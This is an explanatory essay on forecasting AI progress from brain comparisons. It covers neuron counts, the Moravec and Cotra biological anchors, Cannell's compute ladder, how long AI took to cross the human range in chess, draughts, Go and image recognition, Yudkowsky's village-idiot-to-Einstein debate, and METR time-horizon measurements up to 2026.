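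The usual figure for chimpanzees, 28 billion neurons, is an estimate from a scaling rule. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 11 times as heavy. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, close to the human count. For a chimpanzee's brain of about 400 grams, it predicts 27 billion.

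Brain weight would be a worse measure across different groups of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy, because rodent neurons get bigger as they become more numerous. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's weighs 52 grams but has 3.7 billion.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year. The table uses this rate in the formula and compares the result with the evolutionary intervals.

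| Step | Ratio of neurons | Orders of magnitude | Time at fivefold growth | Share of the ladder | Share of evolutionary time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to macaque | 90 | 1.95 | 2.8 years | 63% | 63% |
| Macaque to chimpanzee | 4.4 | 0.64 | 0.9 years | 21% | 30% |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.7 years | 16% | 7% |

The first step is the same share of the total in neurons as in years of evolution, probably by coincidence. The last step, from chimpanzee to human, is more than twice as large a share in neurons as in years. If AI took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, it would need a little under two more years to reach the human level by neuron count, or ten months by evolutionary time.

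Disputes about neuron counts barely affect the length of the last step, from chimpanzee to human. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Across that range, the step takes six to nine months. In Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, Herculano-Houzel puts the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, at 16 billion neurons in humans and six to seven billion in chimpanzees. Counting only those neurons, the step takes six or seven months.

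The choice of ape matters less here than it did for evolutionary time. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, so all three apes rank roughly the same by this measure.

The choice of monkey matters more. An owl monkey has only 1.47 billion neurons. If it represents the monkey level, the step from mouse to monkey shrinks from 2.8 years to 1.9, and the step from monkey to human grows from 0.9 years to 1.8.

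### Lifetime learning and better algorithms

The calculation above mixes neuron count, which roughly measures how fast a brain computes, with training compute, which is the total for a whole training run. A fairer comparison multiplies each brain's neuron count by the time the animal spends learning before adulthood. Using round figures of eight weeks for a mouse, four years for a macaque, 12 for a chimpanzee and 18 for a human, this gives about 11 million neuron-years for a mouse, 26 billion for a macaque, 336 billion for a chimpanzee and 1.5 trillion for a human.

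Better algorithms matter too, because they let developers get the same performance from less computing. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted upward for these efficiency gains. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites figures from the analyst John Crox, who drew on Epoch's data. By Crox's figures, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3.0 times more efficient, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold. His 3.6 is lower than the fivefold rate because it includes projections for the next few years.

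| Step | Orders of magnitude, neurons × years | Time at fivefold growth | Time at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to macaque | 3.37 | 4.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Macaque to chimpanzee | 1.12 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Chimpanzee to human | 0.66 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

Counting childhood makes every step longer but hardly changes the shares, which become 65%, 22% and 13%. The ages are debatable, especially for humans, who keep learning long after 18. If human training lasts 30 years, the last step takes 1.3 years at fivefold growth.

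Faster algorithms shorten every step by the same factor, so they also leave each step's share of the total unchanged, provided that the growth rate stays constant. If improvements came in bursts, the shares would change. Humans have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so one discovery that tripled efficiency would cover that whole step at once. At the average rate Crox reports, better algorithms alone would cover it in a year.

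Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the speed of AI progress alone, without any special change at the human level, made him most sympathetic to a fast takeoff. If every three months AI systems came to match an animal with a brain twice as large, they would go from barely useful to giving their owner a decisive advantage in only months. Effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year, which means it doubles every three and a half months, nearly the pace he described. This supports his fast scenario only if doubling effective compute improves an AI system as much as doubling brain size improves an animal.

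### Moravec's timetable for robots

Hans Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since the 1980s. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated that matching a human retina would take about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take roughly 100 million MIPS.

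In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec used estimates like this to predict four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Generation | Computing power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard-scale | 3,000 MIPS | 2010 |
| Mouse-scale | 100,000 MIPS | 2020 |
| Monkey-scale | 3 million MIPS | 2030 |
| Human-scale | 100 million MIPS | 2040 |

Hardware advanced faster than Moravec predicted. Fast desktop processors passed 100,000 MIPS around 2010, a decade before his date for mouse-scale computing. In 2020 Nvidia introduced a data-centre chip that could perform about 600 trillion simple operations per second, six times his figure for a human brain. This comparison is somewhat generous to the chip, since these operations are simpler than ordinary instructions and the chip cost far more than a household robot's computer would. But even a large correction would leave the hardware years ahead of his timetable.

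Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He expected lizard-scale machines to do many different household and factory jobs and mouse-scale machines to learn on the job, but robots in 2020 mostly did single tasks, such as vacuuming floors. Meanwhile, computers learned to reason in language, which he had expected only from the fourth generation of robots. He was roughly right about the trend in computing power but wrong about the abilities it would bring. A lizard's worth of computing power wasn't enough to build a robot as capable as a lizard, because engineers still had to find the right training methods and data.

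### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the brain to forecast when developers could first afford to train *transformative* AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computing a human brain does. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train a network that does the same amount, and adjusted the answer for future improvements in algorithms.

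Nobody knows the right amount of training, so Cotra used six estimates, which she called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a network the size of a brain, trained by present methods. They differ in whether the network has to learn tasks that take seconds, tasks that take years, or something in between.
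- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is all the computing done by every animal's nervous system since nervous systems appeared.

She weighted these estimates and combined them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Her resulting forecast for transformative AI was centred on the early 2050s.

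The evolution anchor reintroduces evolutionary time, measured as an amount of computing. Cotra multiplied the number of animals alive at a typical moment by the rate at which each one computes and by the time that had passed. Tiny worms called nematodes are so numerous that all other animals barely affect the result. Her total was about 10⁴¹ operations, although Alexander's 2026 review gives 10⁴⁵.

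The choice of quantity makes a large difference when this anchor is applied to the waypoints. Suppose the worms computed at a constant rate for a billion years. Then evolution had done 92% of its computing by the mouse split and 99.4% by the chimpanzee split. A developer whose computing grew fivefold a year would get from the first total to the present one in 19 days, and from the second in about a day and a half. The second figure is close to the one-day step from Joe to Einstein in Yudkowsky's timetable, but it comes from counting hundreds of millions of years of worms that contributed nothing to the human line. An engineer has no reason to repeat their computing, so the evolution anchor makes more sense as an upper limit than as a measure of the distance between waypoints.

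Alexander thinks Cotra was right about the most surprising part, that progress would come mainly from more computing power and would be smooth enough to measure. Her date was probably too late, because she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander says there were about twelve orders of magnitude to cross from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. That takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold rate and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into a later version of Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson, it gave a date of 2030.

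Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly test improvements to a system that doesn't exist yet. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model.

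Her critics were right about different things. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her complicated model might depend on just one or two guesses, and that its forecast of algorithmic progress was a weak one. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research said the model was overconfident because it used single values for growth rates instead of ranges. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that no such shift had happened, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s.

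Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days remains. He counts the corrected date of 2030 in the model's favour because it matches current expectations, but those expectations are also forecasts. Unlike the growth figures, the claim that a brain's worth of computing is about enough has not been checked against events.

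### Animals and networks of similar size

That claim can be tested on animals whose computing power AI systems already match. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), which an intern at Open Philanthropy wrote to check Cotra's approach, compared honeybees with image-recognition models. After a few rewarded examples, bees can learn to tell categories of picture apart, and programmers test models on a similar task called few-shot classification. The study concluded that the results broadly supported Cotra's framework and slightly favoured the view that transformative AI would need less computing power than a human brain.

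Bees and models don't face quite the same test, though. A bee has to fly to the picture, remember it and choose by landing, while its brain does many other things. Image recognition is also one of the skills for which machines had the most data. Matching bees on that task therefore doesn't show that a bee-sized network could do everything a bee's brain does.

Jacob Cannell made a broader comparison in 2022. He multiplied the number of connections in each animal's brain by about 100 signals per second and by the seconds to maturity. A honeybee has a billion connections and matures in a million seconds, which gives 10¹⁷ operations. He then placed animals and AI systems on one list:

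| System | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (image classifier, 2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (plays the video game Minecraft, 2022) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (language model, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell thought the order of the list matched the order of ability well. He ranked VPT between a cat and a raven in intelligence. He also compared networks with parts of brains, putting the best language models of 2022 just below the human language areas. From the trend in training compute, he expected honeybee-level AI between 2012 and 2016, raven-level AI between 2016 and 2024, and human-level AI between 2026 and 2032. He put the chance of general AI by 2032 at 75%.

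Cannell's ranking looks best where the network and the part of the brain do the same job. GPT-3 ranks above the raven, but it couldn't have been expected to control a raven's body and find food. Cannell blamed the lag in robotics partly on the small, low-power computers that fit inside a robot, which he compared to a honeybee's brain. He also judged the systems' abilities himself, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if other people had ranked them without seeing the numbers.

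Computing power alone does not guarantee intelligence. Mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, an entry left out of the table above, used about 5 × 10²⁸ operations between 2018 and 2022, some 5,000 times Cannell's figure for a human brain, and produced no intelligence. Cannell thinks computing power sets a ceiling on ability and that well-designed systems come close to it. On that view, the ladder shows when developers have enough computing power for an ability, though they may achieve the ability later.

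### Elephants, crows and the wrong units

The African elephant complicates any ranking of minds by neuron count. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in its brain, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only about six billion are elsewhere.

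A defender of neuron counts can respond by counting only the cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12–16 billion cortical neurons for humans and 6–11 billion for other large-brained species such as whales and elephants. That puts humans ahead of these species again, but the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion on a count that Cannell cites. He replies that these dolphins mature faster than humans and have little chance to use tools in the open ocean. Both points are plausible, but each exception adds another factor to the measure, and adjusting it after the fact makes it less useful for prediction.

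Crows and ravens pose the opposite problem, because they are more capable than their neuron counts suggest. Both use tools, and Cannell credits ravens with planning, yet a raven has only about 8% as many neurons as a chimpanzee, which puts it more than an order of magnitude lower on the ladder. An AI system that reached the raven's rung could therefore already have some of an ape's abilities, and the forecast for the step from raven to chimpanzee would mean little.

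Within a species, the link between neurons and intelligence is also unclear. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, guppies bred for larger brains seem to perform better, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. Evidence in humans points to a moderate influence that differs between the sexes. Even for primates, whose minds scientists have studied most, the paper describes the evidence as ambiguous on whether neuron counts make an especially large contribution to intelligence.

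The choice of units is a bigger difficulty. A neural network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are more like connections between neurons than like neurons. GPT-3, which could write essays, has 175 billion parameters. If each counted as a neuron, GPT-3 would have twice as many neurons as a human brain. If each counts as a connection, and a neuron has between 1,000 and 2,300 connections, GPT-3 has the equivalent of 75 to 175 million neurons, about as many as one or two mice.

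Counting connections instead of neurons would also change the gaps between animals. A chapter by Herculano-Houzel in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) says limited evidence suggests that the density of connections is similar across species. The total number would then be proportional to brain weight, and a cow would have about as many connections as a chimpanzee, since both brains weigh about 400 grams. The gap between chimpanzee and human would grow from 0.49 orders of magnitude to 0.57, which would take about ten months to cross at fivefold growth per year.

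Networks and brains also learn from very different amounts of experience. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about three billion words by the age of 30, while GPT-3 trained on some 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has far fewer connections than a brain but needed far more language. No single conversion between brains and networks can capture both facts, and a forecast that matches AI to a particular animal depends on choosing one.

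### The threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans

The size difference between chimpanzee and human brains is the most widely used number in this debate, and both sides rely on it. Those who expect a fast takeoff point out that human brains are only three to four times as large, with few obvious differences in design, yet only humans build rockets. AI developers can triple their computing in less than a year. If extra computing improves AI as it improved our ancestors' abilities, a system could go from an ape's abilities to a human's within months and then surpass them.

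Herculano-Houzel offers some support for this. If apes follow the same scaling rule as other primates, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human three times as many as a gorilla. The two steps are proportionally equal, but only the second led to science and cities. She suggests that abilities may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may be a threshold in how much information a brain can process. Tripling the number of neurons would then matter much more in a large brain than in a small one.

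Her counts also support the other side, because the human count is close to what the rule for primates predicts. Cannell, like Yudkowsky, thinks evolution had too little time to redesign the brain, and adds that scientists would probably have found any major new structure by now. If our brains are ordinary primate brains made larger, there may be no special mechanism for AI developers to discover by chance, and they may get the benefits of size gradually as they build larger systems.

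Cannell attributes the large effects of a modest increase in brain size to culture, which he thinks larger brains made possible and which then made still larger brains worth having. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that monkeys probably fail to build civilisations mainly because of how they imitate, socialise and forget, rather than because they are too stupid. On either account, the jump came from a one-time gain that language models have largely had already. Cannell still expects human-level AI soon, because he thinks there will soon be enough computing power for it.

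Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Humans have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so this increase amounts to almost four such triplings in three years. GPT-4 was much better at exams and programming, but mostly it did more reliably what GPT-3 could already attempt, whereas an engineer does things a chimpanzee cannot attempt at all. This is evidence against the idea that every tripling brings a leap in ability. It is much weaker evidence against a threshold at one particular size, because triplings below that threshold would look ordinary too.

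## How long AI takes to cross the human range

Every healthy person has the changes that turned ape minds into human ones. Yudkowsky argued from this in 2008 that Einstein's brain may have differed from a village idiot's by only a few genetic tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from the idiot's much more in design, and a mouse's more still. If the work of building a mind depends on the size of these differences, developers may need decades to match the village idiot but very little additional work to match Einstein.

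Yudkowsky also predicted that this would happen quickly. In his debate with Robin Hanson that year, he said that by a fast rise in ability he meant one lasting hours or weeks rather than years or decades. On that timescale, people would have little time with mediocre AI before brilliant AI arrived.

Programs that play the board game Go took at least 18 years to cross the human range. The best program in 1997, Handtalk, was already inside that range when it won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Scott Alexander recalls on Slate Star Codex that he once thought Go confirmed that AI crosses the human range quickly, but the six months cover only the last step.

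### Crossing times in games and image recognition

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected more such histories and found that most crossings were slow. Chess is the clearest case because players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points against them.

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020). Grace measures from when a program played at a rating of about 800, typical of an adult beginner, until one passed the highest rating any human has held, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A program was playing at about 800 by 1957, and Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 in 2006.

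The starting date is poorly supported. It comes from a graph in Moravec's book *Robot*, and Grace couldn't find his sources. Another article puts a machine above 1,000 as early as 1950, but she chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the range. Many people would end the period in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, which would still make it 40 years long. But winning one match doesn't prove that the machine was the stronger player overall.

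Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Their rate of improvement barely changed as they approached and passed the best humans. At 43 points a year, a program takes 16 years to get from 800 to an average player's 1500. It takes another 32 to reach Carlsen, which is the chess equivalent of going from an average person to Einstein.

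In draughts, Grace relied on results against people, because she had no comparable series of ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program by Arthur Samuel that appeared on television in 1956 and could reportedly beat novices easily. In 1962 it beat a man who became Connecticut state champion four years later, so it was certainly past beginner level by then. The end point is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, so it is fairer to call it about as good as the best human than to call it superhuman.

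AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) covers AI progress from 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, to above 9 professional dan, the top rank. AI Impacts' figure for the video game StarCraft (2020) only covers progress up to a high professional level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers image recognition. In the test, a person or program sees a photograph, names up to five categories and scores a point if one of them is right. The bottom of the human range is the score of an untrained person, and the top is the score of someone who has practised with the categories.

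| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Time spent below the range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 800 (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | about 0 years | 49 years |
| Draughts | Beats novices (about 1956) | Level with the world champion (1994) | 4 to 10 years | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| Go | 30 kyu (before 1987) | Above 9 professional dan (2017) | 0 to 19 years | over 30 years |
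| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | no figure | about 20 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | over 14 years | 3 years |

Some people are weaker than these starting points. Someone who learned the rules of chess this morning will lose to a player rated 800, but may overtake that player within a year without any change in brain design. Much of the gap between beginner and champion therefore comes from practice, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing brains. Among people who had practised equally, the range would be narrower and a program would presumably cross it faster. Grace's figures are still the relevant ones for estimating how long AI will be better than most people at a task but worse than the experts.

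The choice of tasks probably makes crossings look slower than they usually are. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that people compare humans with computers only on tasks where both could win, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Computers passed everyone at multiplication so early that there was no crossing to time. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to answer AI Impacts' question for more skills, also found that researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed an ordinary person.

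Even with these corrections, it is hard to get from 30 or 40 years down to weeks.

### Why similar brains perform so differently

Grace's own explanation is harmful mutations. Every child is born with some new ones, and natural selection removes them slowly, so everybody carries some slightly damaged genes. Suppose each child gets two new mutations that harm the brain, and each mutation lowers the number of offspring by 1%. Mutation and selection balance when people carry an average of 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200 of them. Chance alone would make the number vary, with about two thirds of people carrying between 186 and 214. Somebody with none would be 14 standard deviations better off than average, far outside the range of living people.

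In such a population, the least and most intelligent people differ in how much genetic damage they carry. Grace compares this to a machine that gets worse when someone breaks a random piece. That doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random piece would improve it. So the genetic similarity between people of very low and very high intelligence is poor evidence about how much work engineers would need to take AI from one level to the other.

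Alexander objects that mutations don't solve the original puzzle, because a mouse still seems immeasurably further from Joe than Joe is from Einstein. He is right that we can't use mutations to work out how long AI should take to cross the human range, but they do undermine Yudkowsky's inference that because human brains are similar, they should be similarly hard for AI to match.

Alexander next suggests that our brains weren't built for tasks like arithmetic and chess. A brain solves hard equations of motion to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a couple of operations a second. If people play chess in this roundabout way, bad players are near the lowest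 possible level, and good players have found a way to use more of their brains' computing power.

The table fits this well. The program that Moravec rated at 800 seems to have been the first complete chess program, so machines started chess near the bottom of the human range. Brains evolved to see, and in vision machines spent over 14 years below the human range and only three inside it. But vision is only one example of an evolutionarily old skill, and the gap between an untrained and a trained labeller comes partly from learning the names of categories.

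Alexander's counterexample was driving, which uses eyesight and coordination in much the way our ancestors used them. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. Driverless taxis opened to the public three years later, so the stall was shorter than it looked, at least on mapped streets.

Another commenter attributed the slow crossing in chess partly to how the programs searched. Early programs examined every line of play to a certain depth, and each further half-move multiplied the number of positions by about six, even with good pruning. If computing power doubles every two years, a program can look one half-move deeper about every five years, so exponential growth in hardware produced steady, modest gains in skill. Strong human players avoid most of this work by dismissing bad moves at a glance, and AlphaGo improved abruptly because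 it had learned to do something similar.

The third explanation is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average performance happens to fall inside the human range. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any human driver and never gets lost, but ice or an animal on the road may cause it to make mistakes. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still find positions that computers evaluated wrongly, and human-computer teams played better than either alone.

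Alexander accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average falls in the human range so often. The commenter's point about contests makes this much less surprising, because people lose interest in hopelessly one-sided comparisons and keep making close ones. The explanation also shows why crossing the human range can take so long for a whole job. If a job has five parts that must all succeed, and a machine does four of them right 99% of the time and the fifth half the time, it completes the job 48% of the time. Making the four good parts perfect would raise that only to 50%.

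In *Let's stop making intelligence scale graphs*, Expertium asks people to stop drawing charts that place AI on one line with humans and animals. AI's uneven abilities are a good reason to agree. A system that has passed Einstein in some respects but hasn't reached the village idiot in others has no single position on such a line, so there is no single date when it crosses the human range. Commenters who defend the charts also have a point, because weaknesses can disappear quickly. One recalls a post about a weakness in current models that a new model largely fixed the next day.

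Alexander's last idea is that the intuitive picture was right, because humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among us are large. He imagines a zoological IQ scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, Joe 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee after five years and Einstein 45 years later, spending 37 of those years between the idiot and Einstein.

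The closest thing to a real scale of this kind is the encephalization quotient, which puts mice at 0.5, chimpanzees at 2.5 and humans at 7.5. We can roughly extend it to differences among people using Alexander's sample of 46 men, whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. If the midpoint of that range scores 7.5 and body size is held constant, the smallest brain scores 6.2 and the largest 8.8.

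| Gap | As a ratio | As a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Smallest to largest brain among 46 men | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Measured as a ratio, the gap among the men is by far the smallest of the three, but measured as a difference, it can be larger than the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If AI took ten years to go from mouse to chimpanzee, it would cross the range among the men in about two years if it grew by a fixed percentage each year, or in 13 years if it gained a fixed number of units each year. Both are much longer than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky suggested.

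Brain size is a crude measure of ability, and the scale produces other odd rankings. One commenter puts dolphins at about 4, well above chimpanzees. Alexander thinks brain size understates the differences among people, since most harmful mutations presumably make a brain less efficient without shrinking it. He says he can't find anything except a feeling that it can't be true to rule out Einstein being as far from Joe as Joe is from a mouse, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

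This last explanation predicts a long crossing for every skill, including the old ones, but the crossing for photographs took three years, which counts against it. For board games, the locked computer and the extra computation needed to search deeper explain why the crossing took decades, without assuming that humans are so far above apes. For whole jobs, the mix of parts that AI does well and parts it does badly probably matters more.

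### Yudkowsky's concession

In September 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of youthful idealism. But he noted that it had taken up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers offered him on the subject, apparently the one with Paul Christiano over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

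Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Counting back from September 2025 gives mid-2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. If AI reached the idiot's level only in 2024, the stretch had lasted less than a year and a half by September 2025. Both figures are minimums, since nobody in the exchange claimed that AI had reached Einstein's level by then. Five and a quarter years is about half the decade that one timetable allows for the step from Joe to Einstein, and about 1,900 times the single day that the rival timetable allows.

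As noted earlier, about 7% of the time since our line split from that of mice has passed since it split from that of chimpanzees. The match with Yudkowsky's percentage is a coincidence and doesn't support the idea that AI is following evolution's timetable. The evolutionary figure covers the change from an ape to a human, while Yudkowsky's covers part of the range among humans. Evolution didn't cross that range in sequence, because dull and brilliant people live at the same time. The totals also differ, since one starts with a small mammal and the other with the first computer programs. A like-for-like comparison would require the date when AI reached the chimpanzee level, and there is no agreed date.

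Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed Yudkowsky's remark about the idiot and Einstein on *Buck's Shortform*, his page of brief posts. He had long considered the claim the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being wrong about AI, and complained that they had never publicly faced up to it.

Adam Scholl objected that the chart was making a different point, that the differences we know among people and animals tell us little about how much more intelligent a mind could be. Shlegeris agreed that he had been careless. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly. Yudkowsky was taking back his estimate of the *time* between the two levels, but not his claim that there is a great deal of room above Einstein.

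Thane Ruthenis argued that the slow crossing is specific to language models. They learn by imitating human writing, and text by ordinary people is easy to collect from the internet, so they quickly reached roughly human level. Text that shows how the cleverest people think is scarce, so further progress had to wait for researchers to gradually produce better data and methods. Ruthenis still expects an AI that taught itself from nothing to brilliance in one continuous training run to pass from idiot to Einstein about as fast as the chart suggests, because it would not face this obstacle.

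In 2026, Ruthenis added in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that getting better data now mostly means paying skilled people to write out worked examples, and that developers can't expand this much faster than they already are. He grants that larger models are better at almost everything, but says developers can't make them much larger quickly either.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, disputed that progress had slowed. The length of tasks AI could complete had kept growing after GPT-4 at least as fast as before, and performance had risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Another participant thought the two men agreed about the growth rate but were looking at different spans of time. Ruthenis was comparing one training run, which takes a model from random numbers to fluent conversation within months, with the years of work that followed. Greenblatt was comparing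 one finished model with the next. The second comparison is the one that matters for Grace's kind of crossing time, and there the measurements support Greenblatt.

Another reply was that a model can make up for limited intelligence by knowing an enormous amount, including methods for solving problems. Performance improves only slowly as knowledge grows, so a model that relies on gaining knowledge would move through the human range more slowly than one that was becoming more intelligent. The reply's evidence was that people improve much more over a thousand games of chess or Go than programs do.

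Someone else answered that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play millions against itself. The networks are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks need fewer examples. Both points weaken the evidence from games. The distinction would still explain Yudkowsky's error, because he reasoned about brains of similar design, and a beginner and an expert with similar brains differ most in knowledge.

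One participant defended the old chart as a measure of differences in design. The participant argued that the best and the middling language models of 2025 shared nearly the same architecture and training methods and differed by small improvements, much as Yudkowsky had said about Einstein and the idiot. This may be so, but it shows that developers can take a long time to cover a short distance in design, and forecasters need to estimate that time.

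Others doubted that AI had entered the human range. A model can tutor better than the worst human tutors and still be unable to do most jobs on its own as reliably as the worst professionals in those jobs. If entering the range means fully replacing the worst professionals, AI may not have entered it yet.

### Measurements up to late 2026

Results from the olympiad that settled Yudkowsky's bet show fast progress near the top of the human range. Google DeepMind reported in July 2024 that its systems had reached silver-medal level, one point below gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. AI systems reached gold-medal level a year later. Most adults, however, would solve none of the six problems, so a score of zero doesn't distinguish an average adult from a mouse. The contest can measure a system's progress only once it is already among the best school-age mathematicians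 in the world.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, starts at an even higher level. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the problems in between and cut the section from 50 to 43, but those changes could not account for so large a rise. In 14 months, AI went from a level that most mathematicians can't reach to one that no single mathematician could be expected to match across so many fields.

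METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, has a longer series. Its *50% time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
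| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the first three values, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the last two. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or once every four and a half months.

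Task length is only loosely connected to the spread between weak and strong people. Employers give newcomers tasks of minutes or hours and experienced staff projects that last months. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, it would grow from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours around the end of 2028, nearly six years after GPT-4, whose horizon was a few minutes. METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the later part of this growth is so far an extrapolation.

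*Thomas Kwa's Shortform* lists reasons not to read too much into METR's time horizons. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, since some are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because its failures on longer tasks may take people longer to fix. Finally, the timings of human workers vary a lot, and METR's averages would be about 25% longer if it combined them differently. Making every task 25% longer would shift each date by a month or two without changing the doubling time.

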